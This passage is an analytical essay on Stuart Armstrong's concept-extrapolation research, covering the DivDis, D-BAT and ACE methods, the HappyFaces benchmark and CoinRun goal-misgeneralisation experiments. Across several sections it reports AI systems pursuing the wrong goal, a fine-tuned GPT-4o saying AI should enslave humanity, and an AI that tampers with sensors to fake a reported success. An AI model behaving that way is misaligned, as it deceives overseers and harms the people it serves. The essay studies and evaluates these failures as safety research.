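*(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* (2022), a survey of the field, summarises Armstrong's plan as keeping all the extensions of the reward data that are consistent with training and then picking a safe one. It gives the example of a classifier trained on pictures of lions and huskies. Every lion is in the desert and every husky is in the snow, so a classifier can score perfectly by recognising either the animal or the background. Ordinary training produces one classifier, which often relies on whichever feature is easier to learn, and its perfect score does not show that another was possible. If it relies on the background, it may mislabel a husky photographed on a beach.

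The procedure has three steps.

1. Train two or more classifiers that all label the training pictures correctly but use different features.
2. Run them on new, unlabelled pictures and find where they disagree. They will agree about a lion in the desert and disagree about the husky on the beach.
3. Use further information to choose one of them, ask a person, or act in a way that is acceptable under all of them.

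The same problem occurs in medicine. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) cites a collection of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had a thin drain in the chest to treat it. A classifier can learn to rely on the drain, and will then do badly on patients who have not yet been treated.

Armstrong told Daniel Filan on AXRP that people tend to worry about how to choose among candidate extensions of a concept, but he thought generating the right one was harder. If an AI has generated both "make people happy" and "make videos of happy people" as interpretations of its goal, its designers can tell it which they meant, but they can't do that if it has generated only the second.

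The list cannot be complete, though. Armstrong described a task in which each picture shows one digit above another, either two zeros or two ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. But every curve of every digit also predicts the label, so the pictures contain hundreds of features and a classifier could rely on any of them. Further data narrows the list. If many later pictures show a zero above a one, the useful distinction is between top and bottom, but if they show digits whose left and right halves don't match, the program needs a different one. Armstrong said he learned this from the experiments, not from the theory.

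### Networks that learn to disagree

In 2022, two groups of researchers working in parallel published methods for generating candidate classifiers. Both methods require the classifiers to be right on labelled pictures and to differ from one another on unlabelled ones.

Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, trains one neural network with several output layers, or heads. The heads share the same processing of the picture and then each give their own answer. Training minimises

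Σ L(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ I(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σ D(fᵢ).

L(fᵢ) is the error of head i on the labelled pictures. I(fᵢ, fⱼ) is the mutual information between two heads' answers on the unlabelled pictures, meaning how much one head's answer reveals about the other's. D(fᵢ) measures how far a head's overall mix of labels is from the mix the researchers expect, which stops a head from calling every new picture a lion. The λs set how much each penalty counts.

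Rewarding the heads for disagreeing would not ensure that they use different features. Suppose one head classifies each new picture by whether the background is sand or snow, and another always gives the opposite answer. They disagree completely, but both rely only on the background. Since each head's answer can be predicted from the other's, their mutual information is as high as if they were identical, and the DivDis penalty rules the pair out.

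To choose a head, the program finds the unlabelled pictures on which the heads differ most, gets labels for a few of them, and keeps the head that does best. A person can instead look at which parts of a training picture each head responds to. If one responds to the husky and the other to the snow, the person can pick the right one without new labels.

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on photographs of water birds and land birds, using a training set in which every water bird was over water and every land bird over land. They scored each method on the combination of bird and background that it handled worst. DivDis, with two heads and 16 extra labels, scored 82.4 per cent. Two networks trained separately scored 34.8 per cent, or 36.0 when extra labels were used to choose between them. The labels helped little because both networks had learned much the same thing. DivDis was less impressive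 on celebrity faces, scoring 55.0 per cent in the worst group. A rival method scored 81.1 per cent when its developers could tune it with labels for the misleading feature, but 40.6 when they couldn't.

The other method is D-BAT, from Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*. It trains separate networks one after another. The first learns in the ordinary way, and the next minimises its error on the labelled pictures plus a penalty for agreeing with the first on the unlabelled ones. For each unlabelled picture, the penalty is a multiple of

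−log(p₁(lion) × p₂(husky) + p₁(husky) × p₂(lion)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two networks give. If both are 90 per cent sure of a lion, the expression comes to about 1.71. If one is 90 per cent sure of a lion and the other 90 per cent sure of a husky, it falls to about 0.20.

In one of Pagliardini and colleagues' experiments, each digit had its own colour in training and a random colour in testing. Ordinary training scored 12.3 per cent, close to guessing among ten digits, and D-BAT scored 90.2. On tissue slides from a hospital that had supplied no training data, D-BAT raised tumour detection accuracy from 80.3 to 93.1 per cent. On pictures of household objects in different styles, where no single misleading feature dominated, it made almost no difference (51.1 per cent against 50.4).

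### What the methods depend on

Pagliardini and colleagues warned that badly chosen unlabelled pictures can introduce a new shortcut. If these pictures are easy to tell apart from the training pictures, a network can meet both requirements by applying one rule to the training pictures and the opposite rule to the unlabelled ones, without learning anything about animals.

In the most thorough follow-up, *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found that each of the two methods works best with a different mixture of unlabelled pictures. To see why, suppose that in the lions and huskies example one classifier recognises animals perfectly, another recognises backgrounds perfectly, and the unlabelled pictures contain equal numbers of each animal. The table shows how the two classifiers' answers are related.

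| Share of unlabelled animals on their usual background | Mutual information | Pictures on which the classifiers agree |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 bit | 0% |
| A quarter | 0.19 bits | 25% |
| Half | 0 bits | 50% |
| All | 1 bit | 100% |

DivDis rewards low mutual information, so it favours the correct pair of classifiers when half the animals are on their usual background. If none are, the correct pair gets the highest possible penalty, and the method moves towards classifiers that use some blend of animal and background. D-BAT rewards low agreement, so it does best when every lion is in the snow and every husky is in the desert. With an even mixture, it pushes the second classifier to disagree more often than a correct one would. In Benoit and colleagues' tests, using the wrong mixture lowered accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. If all the animals are on their usual background, neither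 method can work, because the two rules give the same answer for every picture.

Adding more candidates doesn't solve this. For two labels and a thousand unlabelled pictures, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to label the pictures, and a flexible enough network could produce any of them. Benoit and colleagues prove that there could be 1,999 classifiers, every two of them disagreeing on at least half the pictures, with none doing better than chance. In practice, the methods succeed with two candidates because a network's design and the pictures it first trained on make it more likely to learn some rules than others.

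That makes the choice of network critical. Moving from the best network to the second best lowered the score by 10 to 20 points, and a network's success at ordinary image recognition didn't predict how well it would do. Adding candidates to the second-best network didn't bring its score up to the best network's. On the bird pictures, D-BAT scored 57.1 per cent with both two and five candidates. Which network did best also depended on the unlabelled pictures. With one set, a simple network scored 89.2 per cent and a more elaborate one 56.7, and with another set they scored 55.4 and 77.0.

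Benoit and colleagues assumed that someone would always pick the best candidate, so these failures all occurred in generating the list. The findings fit Armstrong's observation about the digits, since both imply that the new data determine which features a program can separate. This is a serious limitation for safety because developers can collect examples only of situations they know can occur, such as huskies on beaches, and not of a future that nobody has imagined. An AI that has to supply its own examples would need a good enough model of the world to imagine the right ones. Aligned AI's method, ACE, belongs to the same family and faces the same difficulty.

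### Choosing, asking or compromising

*What is Aligned AI / Stuart Armstrong working on?* lists some ways to pick a safe candidate, including being cautious, deferring to people, and automatically filtering out goals such as deception or killing everyone.

Armstrong's usual suggestion for being cautious is to add the logarithms of the candidate rewards. Suppose an AI has 100 units of resources, and one unit can make either one person happy or a thousand videos of happy people. If the AI simply adds people and videos, it will spend everything on videos, because 100,000 videos outweigh 100 people. If it spends x units on people, the sum of the logarithms is

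log(x) + log(1,000 × (100 − x)),

which is highest when x is 50. The cheapness of the videos makes no difference, because it only adds a constant. The AI wastes half its resources, but 50 people are happy.

Armstrong thinks most human values allow this kind of compromise because people care less about getting more of something once they have plenty of it. Few people could say how many lives the *Mona Lisa* is worth, but almost any answer leads to a world with both art and living people. The method fails when one candidate is the opposite of another. An AI could satisfy both a wish for paperclips and a wish for human happiness, but there is no good compromise between a wish for happiness and a wish for suffering. Armstrong called the method "more a placeholder than a full method".

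He also described asking a person as a stopgap for current systems, and thought people often misunderstood his approach as relying on it. One of his readers explained why it might not work for a more advanced AI. An image classifier can show someone two pictures, but an advanced AI may find that two very complicated ideas, neither of which has a name in any human language, no longer coincide. It could use its own intelligence to find a good way to ask the question if it wanted to know what people meant. But then its safety would depend on its wanting to know, and asking people would no longer protect against a fault in that motivation.

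### Whether there is one right extension

On AXRP, Filan mostly asked how widely the idea applies. When he asked what the theory consisted of, Armstrong used the gas laws again. A physicist who moves to a model of bouncing atoms can translate its predictions back into the old terms. If they match the old law, she has gained detail without losing anything. If they don't, she has also found an error in that law, and the size of the mismatch in typical conditions measures how much the two models differ.

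An old concept may have several successors or none. Armstrong's example was temperature, which began as the difference between a hot day and a cold one. One successor is the physicist's quantity, which relates energy to entropy, and another is the sensation of heat, which neuroscientists study. The ancient Greek elements have no real successor in modern physics, though the Greeks' prediction that a stone will sink in a pond still holds. Filan objected that people still talk about air and fire and mostly agree on what they are. Armstrong asked whether the gas on another planet would be air.

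He thought a concept extends easily when it was always an approximation to something simple, which is often true in physics. Nobody has found anything simple that human values approximate. Some moral ideas, including human rights, have still extended well. Human rights did so partly because the line between humans and other animals is so clear. The fiercest arguments are about embryos and fetuses, where the line is less clear. If Neanderthals had survived in large numbers, people would have had to widen the idea of human rights or work out a new one, perhaps for beings who didn't care about some of the things we value.

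Armstrong's favourite example of success is the path from the declaration that "all men are created equal" to votes for women, a result its authors did not intend. He inferred that people can extend values well, though they sometimes do it badly, and that no theory shows that an AI must succeed or must fail. When he announced the company, a reader questioned this kind of evidence because people have extended their values while living among others of similar power, who could resist them and were usually worth cooperating with. Their record is therefore weak evidence of how well a person would do without those restraints, let alone a machine. Armstrong replied that he gave the human record little weight except as something to investigate. I think the reader's point is strong, because the suffragettes had to fight for their extension of the idea against people who preferred a narrower one.

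Filan also asked whether work on pictures of faces would reveal anything about extending legal equality. Armstrong said that this was a practical question, and that if he knew the answer he would already have a decent theory. He was using pictures to develop a theory, as physicists have used simple thought experiments, rather than planning to improve an image classifier step by step until it could handle morality. He would trust the method with a powerful AI only if the theory seemed solid enough. Filan worried that a powerful AI might need adjustments that no image classifier would reveal.

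Filan asked what a programmer would actually write to rule out absurd extensions, such as a value that reverses when the record of Bitcoin transactions reaches a certain length. Armstrong suggested scoring each extension on several criteria, including simplicity, agreement with the person's meta-preferences, and a rule against reversals for no reason. He accepted that such a rule would contain a human judgement, and compared it to a filter that treats list articles as clickbait. Although the filter looks purely technical, its programmer has made a decision about what is good for people, because "clickbait" means something that attracts their attention without doing them any good. Deciding what counts as a reasonable extension therefore requires normative assumptions too.

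### Extending ideas or idealising people

Several readers thought Armstrong had renamed an older proposal, Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. Yudkowsky suggested in 2004 that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. For the cake eater, the AI would work out what a wiser, better-informed version of her would choose. Concept extrapolation instead starts from her existing ideas of "a treat" and "healthy" and works out how they apply to a food she has never encountered.

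Armstrong replied that a program can carry features from one model to another before it has any information about people, whereas Yudkowsky's proposal needs an AI that can already identify what "person" and "want" refer to. Armstrong also worried that a process for idealising someone could settle on a terrible result, though he thought Yudkowsky's later version had less of this problem. The two approaches differ clearly when a program is generating candidates, but less clearly when it has to choose between them. Armstrong's own options for choosing include idealised human feedback and people's wishes about how their values should develop, and both again rely on an improved version of the person.

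### Necessary and almost sufficient

Armstrong argued in 2026 that alignment requires value extrapolation because nobody can define ideas such as suffering or freedom for every possible future, and an AI looking for the best way to reach its goal will be led to exactly the strange cases where the definition fails. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) reach the same conclusion in *Concept Extrapolation*.

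Armstrong tested the claim against methods that seem to avoid the problem, some of which he had worked on himself. Researchers can make an AI indifferent to being switched off, so that it never resists. But it won't protect its off switch, and might melt it down to make a commemorative coin. People want an AI that respects the purpose of the switch, which requires an extended idea of what a well-meaning assistant would do. Relying on the free and informed choices of a human supervisor has a similar problem. An AI that threatens its supervisor is clearly coercing her. But if her child is about to die and there's no time to explain, she would want the AI to say so and tell her what to do, as long as it hadn't arranged the emergency.

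To illustrate sufficiency, he used *The Lord of the Rings*. Frodo can follow the instruction to throw the ring into the fires of Mount Doom without being told that renaming his house "Mount Doom" and using the fireplace doesn't count. An AI that extended concepts this well would need only a short list of principles.

The argument that an AI must extend values correctly to be aligned is persuasive for a powerful AI acting in unfamiliar conditions. It is weaker, as Armstrong accepts, for an AI that people keep to narrow tasks. The claim that extending values correctly is sufficient for alignment is close to true by definition. If it means reaching the conclusions that people would want in every new situation, then an AI that does this and acts on the result is aligned, but defining it this way doesn't make the problem easier to solve.

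A reader made much the same point in 2022, asking how Armstrong would know that he had solved the problem. The reader also asked how solving it would differ from solving alignment if the test was whether an AI's actions turned out well. Armstrong answered that he would rely on knowledge of the algorithm and theorems about it, not only on behaviour. He compared the problem to the moon landing. Nobody had landed on the moon in 1968, but NASA had solved related problems, such as getting into space and reconnecting two modules. It knew the laws of physics and the design of its lander, and engineers could test the plan by asking, for instance, what would happen if the lunar surface conducted electricity in an unusual way.

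Armstrong would want value extrapolation to succeed wherever people could test it fully, for example in an AI that ran a school well from a list of moral principles. He would also want good results on parts of harder problems, failed attempts to break the method, inspections of the AI's internal workings, and a theory that covered extreme situations. The reader replied that researchers were already aiming for most of this. The theory would be new, the reader said, but understanding how values extend looked about as hard as understanding how machine learning generalises at all. Armstrong agreed that the list wasn't very original.

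NASA's engineers could rely on physics they had tested on Earth to hold on the moon. Extending human values to new situations would require a theory as reliable as that physics, and Armstrong's own doubts about his formalism suggest that there isn't one yet.

### Whether a capable AI would notice for itself

An AI that can do science has to deal with confounded evidence all the time. If it can work out that a drug trial has mixed up two causes, it should also notice that every lion in its training pictures was in the desert. In the discussion of *General alignment plus human values, or alignment via human values?*, Rohin Shah accepted that any safe AI would contain some information about human values, but thought this was a very weak conclusion because a superintelligent AI would obviously have that information. He thought even GPT-3, a language model from 2020, already contained a great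 deal of it, possibly more than he knew himself.

This is convincing as an argument about knowledge. A current language model told about the lions and huskies can explain the problem at once and suggest which pictures to collect. Armstrong's main reply is about motivation. In *Value generalisation 2* (2026), he writes that it does people no good if an AI deduces the values they would have wanted it to have and then follows different ones. An AI that learned in training to seek clicks on a button marked "happy" may later understand that its designers cared about happiness and still seek clicks. His solution is to build the method of extending values into the AI's goals from the start.

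He adds that failed predictions can correct scientific concepts but not moral ones. An AI can drop the concept of a human being and track atoms if that predicts better. But an AI with the goal of protecting human beings still needs some concept of what to protect, and it can't determine the right one by experiment.

Armstrong also doubts that current models are as good at noticing as they seem. He gave Claude Fable 5 a puzzle in which a scientist defines human beings by their upright stature and lack of natural clothing. A listener seizes "one of his fellows" by the neck and argues that this small, pale, rather stupid creature isn't human. Claude replied that the creature was human. It mentioned the story of Diogenes, who mocked Plato's definition of man as a featherless biped by holding up a plucked chicken, but it didn't consider that the creature might be a chicken. This is one deliberately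 misleading prompt, as Armstrong says, and plenty of people would fall for it too. A commenter pointed out that Diogenes's audience could see the chicken, while Claude had only a few words to go on.

His other example is that fully autonomous cars don't exist because they can't cope reliably with novelty. This is overstated, since Waymo runs a paid driverless service in several American cities. But the company keeps its cars to limited areas, and its staff can advise them remotely when they meet something confusing. Armstrong told his commenters that both sides can find support in this kind of evidence. He says his programme doesn't depend on which side is right, since better generalisation in ordinary AI would only make it more urgent to get the values right.

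The most direct evidence about motivation comes from *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Jan Betley and colleagues further trained the language model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant supplying insecure computer code without warning the user. The examples were consistent with both a narrow habit of writing bad code and a general willingness to harm people. When asked about unrelated subjects, the model sometimes said that AI should enslave humanity or gave dangerous advice. It gave such answers about 20 per cent of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model almost never did. The effect largely disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The version published in *Nature* in January 2026 reports rates of up to about 50 per cent in a more capable model.

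This is close to the lion and husky problem, with character traits in place of animals and backgrounds. The training examples fit more than one goal, and the model often generalised to the broader and worse one. Training on 6,000 code samples probably didn't erase its knowledge that people don't want to be enslaved, so that knowledge didn't determine which values it acted on. The result with the security class is more encouraging, because a small change in context was enough to rule out the malicious reading. Developers may be able to do the same deliberately by choosing examples that fit only the trait they want.

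One of Armstrong's commenters is more optimistic, arguing that language models absorb human motives along with human knowledge because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing. Their values should therefore extend to about as many new situations as people's do. On this view, emergent misalignment is an exception in which training has led the model to act like fictional villains or real psychopaths, which would explain why the bad traits appear together. The view also implies that an AI with ordinary human motives would have ordinary human faults, such as behaving worse when nobody is watching.

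How much of this matters depends on how closely an AI's motives have to match ours. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (November 2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that an AI with quite alien motives can still be safe if it follows instructions safely in the situations that matter, especially those where it could seize power or do irreversible harm. Its ideas of honesty and harm have to extend well enough for it to refuse in those cases, but they don't have to be ideas that anyone would want an all-powerful AI to pursue without limit. This standard is much lower than Armstrong's and seems to me more realistic for AI that people still supervise. But developers can't safely test an AI by giving it a real chance to seize power, so even under Carlsmith's standard they have to rely on its ideas extending correctly to a case they haven't been able to test.

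## Testing the ACE algorithm on images and a video game

In 2022, Aligned AI released a benchmark called HappyFaces. In its labelled pictures, every smiling face has the word "HAPPY" written across it and every unsmiling face has the word "SAD". A program could classify all of these correctly by using either the expression or the word. An ordinary neural network is likely to learn the word, which is more prominent. If its developers wanted it to detect emotions, it would then classify a miserable person captioned "HAPPY" as happy. Learning the expression would instead be the mistake if they wanted it to read text.

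Entrants therefore must produce two classifiers, one for each feature. They can also use unlabelled pictures, some of which are *cross-type*, such as a smiling face with the word "SAD". The *mix rate* is the share of cross-type pictures. A low mix rate makes the task harder because the two features disagree in fewer pictures. The test set contains equal numbers of all four combinations.

A score of 75 per cent means very little on this test, because two classifiers that both read the word will average that. The word classifier is right every time and the expression classifier is right half the time. The benchmark's two official measures are the lowest mix rate at which both classifiers exceed 90 per cent, and average performance over mix rates from 0 to 30 per cent, with 1 as a perfect score. Aligned AI's own method, then unpublished, scored 92.5 per cent at a mix rate of 10 per cent, and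 0.903 on the second measure. The company compared it with DivDis, which is at a disadvantage when the mix rate is this low.

One reader thought the test was closer to sorting pictures than to extending a goal. A program could sort the unlabelled pictures into four clusters and use the labelled pictures to identify which clusters were "happy" and "sad". It could then label one of the remaining two clusters "happy" and the other "sad", and swap those labels to get the second classifier. The reader didn't expect this method to win, but it shows how much entrants know in advance. They know there are exactly two features to find, which an AI in a new situation wouldn't know.

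Aligned AI later described a harder case, in which smiling faces had a red bar under them and frowning faces a blue one. A coloured bar is much easier for a network to learn than an expression. The company reported that ACE separated the two features, but gave no accuracy figure.

### When an agent learns the wrong goal

A classifier that relies on the wrong feature produces wrong labels, but an agent with the same fault can do more damage because it competently pursues the wrong goal. This is called *goal misgeneralisation*. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of it and distinguished it from capability failure, in which an agent in a new setting does nothing sensible.

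The simplest formal definition comes from Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*. Let R be the intended reward, E the training environments and E′ the test environments. Write π for the agent's policy and π(R) for a policy that is best for R. The agent misgeneralises if there is another reward function R′ such that

in E: π ≈ π(R′) ≈ π(R)

in E′: π ≈ π(R′), but π(R′) is not close to π(R).

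Taken literally, this definition is too broad. The greedy explanation of the cake eater gave a reward of 1 to whatever she did, and any agent's behaviour can be explained the same way. An agent that runs into walls at random maximises a reward function that favours running into those walls. Any agent that succeeds in training and fails in the test would therefore count as misgeneralising.

Langosco and colleagues avoid this by limiting the goals they consider and comparing two explanations of the agent's path, τ. The first is that the agent is pursuing some goal R, and the second is that it is following a fixed rule d with no goal behind it:

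p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × η(d).

Each η is a prior that sets how plausible a goal or rule is before anyone sees the path. An agent misgeneralises if its test reward is low and p_agent is, on average, the larger of the two.

They checked this on a 20-by-20 grid, where each possible goal was to reach a particular square. The formula gave simulated walkers a 0.9999 probability of pursuing a goal if they went straight to where the goal used to be, and 0.07 if they wandered about after starting in an unfamiliar place. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is hard to define, and that the calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments. In their video games, they judged the agents by watching their behaviour.

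Good results in training can't rule the problem out. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if two goals have the same best policies in every training situation but very different ones somewhere else, there is a highly capable agent that does as well as possible in training and pursues the wrong goal elsewhere. The proof doesn't show how likely ordinary training is to produce such an agent, which depends on what is easy for networks to learn.

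### The coin at the end of the level

The standard example uses CoinRun, a simple platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how well agents cope with new levels. A character starts at the far left and has to get past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin at the far right, which is the only reward. A level ends when the character dies or takes the coin, or after 1,000 time steps. A program generates the levels, so researchers can make as many as they need.

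Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the coin in its usual place, then put it at random positions in the test levels. The agents still avoided obstacles competently but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. In a maze game, a mouse trained with cheese in the top right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. In a third game, agents needed keys to open chests, and only the chests gave a reward. Agents trained where keys were scarce kept collecting them when there were twice as many keys as chests.

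More varied training greatly reduces the problem. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels was enough. Rohin Shah and other researchers replicated the original failure in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could also handle coins placed elsewhere. Both remedies require developers to know which feature to vary and to supply the right reward when they vary it.

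Langosco and colleagues also looked at the agent's critic, the part that estimates future reward. Its estimates were highest at the end of the level, and seeing a coin had no detectable effect on them. They then changed the game so that the agent could pass through the end wall. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent ran through the wall in all 114 trials in which it got that far. The training data therefore fit at least three goals: get the coin, reach the wall and keep moving right.

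The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the moved coin as its example of goal misgeneralisation.

### The September 2023 experiment

Armstrong and colleagues first trained a standard agent in the same way, on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps with the coin always at the right. On 50,000 test levels with the coin in random places, it got the coin 59.13 per cent of the time. An agent moving right will often hit the coin by accident, so they compared this result with that of a simple program that chose at random between moving right and moving diagonally up or down to the right. The program got the coin in 55.50 per cent of levels.

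The ACE agent went through five steps.

1. It trained on the ordinary levels and recorded which situations led to a reward. Each record contained the last two images and a grey bar that showed the agent's action.
2. It explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, moving mainly to the right. It saved images from the first 50 time steps of each and received no reward information.
3. ACE compared these images with the training records and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.
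4. A person looked at two pictures, one that scored highly on each candidate, and picked the coin. This choice between two options is one bit of information.
5. The agent trained for another 100,000 time steps in the new levels, using its own estimate of the chosen reward.

A second version, the "prudent" agent, did without the person and maximised the average of the two candidates.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Points above the simple program | Lead relative to the standard agent's |
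|---|---|---|---|
| Simple program that moves right | 55.50% | 0 | None |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 | 1 |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% | 9.92 | 2.7 |
| ACE agent with one bit of feedback | 71.70% | 16.20 | 4.5 |

Armstrong and colleagues described the result as a more than four-fold improvement, which comes from dividing 16.20 by 3.63. But the ACE agent got only about 21 per cent more coins than the standard agent, and missed the coin in 28 per cent of levels instead of 41 per cent. Half of the gain over the standard agent came without human feedback. The prudent agent was already 6.29 points ahead, and the person's choice added 6.28.

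The agents' behaviour also supports the claim that ACE changed the goal. In one level, both agents jumped over the coin and reached the right-hand wall. The standard agent kept jumping against the wall, while the ACE agent went back for the coin. In another level, the coin was just in front of some monsters. The standard agent stayed on the left, but the ACE agent jumped straight to the coin, which ended the level before the monsters could reach the agent.

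### How much of the gain came from ACE

The ACE agent had 100,000 steps of practice in levels with randomly placed coins, and the standard agent had none. This was only 0.05 per cent of the original training, but it took place in the kind of level used in the test. A fairer comparison would have given the standard agent the same practice with a reward for reaching the right-hand end. If its score had stayed near 59 per cent, the improvement would clearly have come from the new reward function. The example of the agent going back for the coin makes this explanation likely, but a few examples can't show how much of the 12.57-point difference was due to practice.

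The four-fold figure also depends heavily on the simple program's score. The ratio would have been 3.2 if that program had scored two points lower and 8.7 if it had scored two points higher, with no change in either trained agent. Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, the rate at which an agent would hit an invisible coin. Even their agents that had never seen a coin away from the end missed it less often than they would have missed an invisible one. Armstrong and colleagues note that their own scores are quite different from the original study's because of the different baseline. One of the original study's authors confirmed the difference to them and considered their scoring method reasonable.

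With 50,000 test levels, chance differences between levels would change each score by only about 0.2 points. Differences between training runs could be larger, but the paper gives only one score for each agent, with no range over repeated runs. Scores also depend on how agents choose their moves. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026), CoinRun agents with only 8 million steps of training scored 5.72 out of 10 on unseen levels when they drew moves from their learned probabilities. The same agents scored 3.57 when they always took the likeliest move, barely better than the 3.28 for random play. Armstrong and colleagues don't state which rule their agents used, and longer training may reduce the difference between the two rules.

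They also don't report how often an agent trained with the true reward would get the coin in these levels. Some of the ACE agent's failures were probably deaths on the way to the coin, which aren't evidence about its goal. Without the true-reward agent's success rate as an upper limit, we can't tell how close 71.70 per cent is to a complete solution.

ACE produced two candidates, one of which was right. The wall would have been a reasonable third candidate. A longer list wouldn't make the choice much harder, since a person could pick one goal from a thousand with about ten yes-or-no answers. Lee and colleagues prove a similar result for choosing between classifiers with labelled examples: the number of labels needed grows only logarithmically with the number of candidates. The hard part is getting the right goal onto the list. CoinRun makes that easier than most settings because the coin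 is a distinct object that appears in the images, which also made the person's choice easy. Armstrong and colleagues expected later versions to make the choice without a person.

The paper describes ACE as "a proprietary algorithm" and doesn't explain how it produces its candidates, so nobody outside the company could check the result by rebuilding the agent. Its title claims to solve goal misgeneralisation, but its conclusion describes success in one test environment only as "a good start". The experiment is good evidence that a program can recover a hidden second goal without new rewards when that goal is easy to see.

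### The published algorithm

Two years later, *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) presented a version of ACE for pictures and text. Like DivDis and D-BAT, it trains two classifiers on the labelled data and requires them to disagree on some of the unlabelled data. The new idea is to make them disagree confidently, but only on the examples where they already seem most likely to differ.

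In HappyFaces, one kind of cross-type picture is a smiling face with the word "SAD". ACE estimates how likely each unlabelled picture is to belong to this group and selects the k likeliest. For each of those it adds the penalty

−log p₁(happy) − log p₂(sad),

where p₁ is the first classifier's probability and p₂ the second's. If the first is 70 per cent sure of "happy" and the second 60 per cent sure of "sad", the penalty is 0.87. When both reach 95 per cent, it falls to 0.10. ACE does the same for unsmiling faces with the word "HAPPY", and leaves the classifiers free to agree on everything else. This is a form of *self-training*, in which a program treats its own best guesses as if they were labels.

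The researchers set a lower bound on the mix rate, and this bound determines k. If the bound for one group is 5 per cent and the batch has 100 pictures, k is 5. During training, ACE raises the bound steadily from zero so that the first guesses, which are the least reliable, have less influence.

This addresses a weakness that Benoit and colleagues had found in the earlier methods, which depend on the right mixture of unlabelled data. Daniels and colleagues prove that with DivDis and D-BAT, the correct pair of classifiers gets the lowest possible penalty at only one mix rate, whereas with ACE it does so whenever the true mix rate is at or above the bound. The proof doesn't guarantee that training will find the correct pair, because other pairs may score equally well. A bound of zero would satisfy the condition but require no disagreement.

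Daniels and colleagues tested ACE on six datasets in which two features always occurred together in training. One was an artificial grid of points, and two combined pictures of clothes or vehicles with handwritten digits. The other three were photographs of birds and of celebrities, like those in the DivDis tests, and pairs of sentences. In the sentence task, every contradiction in training contained a negative word such as "not", so a program could identify contradictions from negative words alone. ACE did better than the rival methods when its bound was correct and fairly close to the true mix rate.

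They also used the ordinary version of the bird photographs, in which a few training birds are on the unusual background. The table shows the average accuracy of each method's two classifiers, and the bird classifier's accuracy on its worst combination of bird and background.

| Method | Bird, average | Background, average | Bird, worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% |
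| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% |
| ACE with a bound of 10% | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% |
| ACE with a bound of 50% | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% |

ACE's clearest advantage is in finding the background, the feature nobody had labelled. Its lead over DivDis on the worst combination is small compared with the variation in the DivDis score, which was about 8 points between runs. D-BAT's low scores are partly due to the set-up, since its average accuracy on birds rose to 89.6 per cent when the researchers also supplied background labels.

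The two ACE rows differ only in the bound, and with the lower of the two bounds, ACE did little better than ordinary training on the worst combination, so choosing the bound is a serious practical problem. Daniels and colleagues suggest training with many different bounds and picking the highest that doesn't noticeably increase the loss on held-out data. This worked very well on the artificial pictures and moderately well on the photographs. But they set the threshold for "noticeably" using the true mix rate and the test results, which a developer with a new problem wouldn't have.

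Like the earlier methods, ACE can produce classifiers that disagree because of an irrelevant feature of the new pictures, such as the lighting. All the experiments used two classifiers, so they don't test how ACE would handle three or more plausible goals. None of them involved HappyFaces or a video game, so they don't make the CoinRun result any easier to check. Aligned AI partly funded the work, and no independent group appears to have published a replication of ACE.

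### Detecting a false report of success

The paper's last experiment is closer to AI safety. Suppose an AI has to protect a diamond, and several sensors report whether the diamond is still there. The AI could keep the diamond safe, or it could let a thief take it and tamper with the sensors. Armstrong had described this kind of problem as splintering between a goal and the measurements that represent it.

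The researchers had trusted examples, in which the measurements were always accurate, and untrusted ones, in which about 10 per cent of the apparent successes were fake. They treated the untrusted examples as unlabelled and trained one classifier to predict what the sensors would report and another to predict what had really happened. In these data, the AI never tampered when the outcome was good, so the classifiers only had to disagree on cases where the sensors reported success but the real outcome was failure.

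The score is the probability that a method ranks a random genuine success above a random fake one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best existing method, which looks for cases where some sensors contradict others, scored 0.985 on the diamond task and 0.961 on a task with generated stories. ACE came within 0.01 of that method on the diamond task. On the stories, ACE did worse than that method but much better than two simpler ones. ACE beat DivDis on both tasks.

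ACE didn't use contradictions between sensors, which could be an advantage against an AI skilful enough to tamper with all of them and leave none. The experiment didn't test this directly, since its data contained failed attempts at tampering. The language models were also tiny by current standards, with 350 million and 1 billion parameters.

### Other attempts on the same problem

Asking for help is the most obvious alternative to ACE. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent hand control to an expert when it was uncertain. The expert was a second agent trained on levels with randomly placed coins. Any amount of help improved the score, but the agent mostly asked for it when it had reached the right-hand wall and there was no coin, and rarely when it passed the coin on the way.

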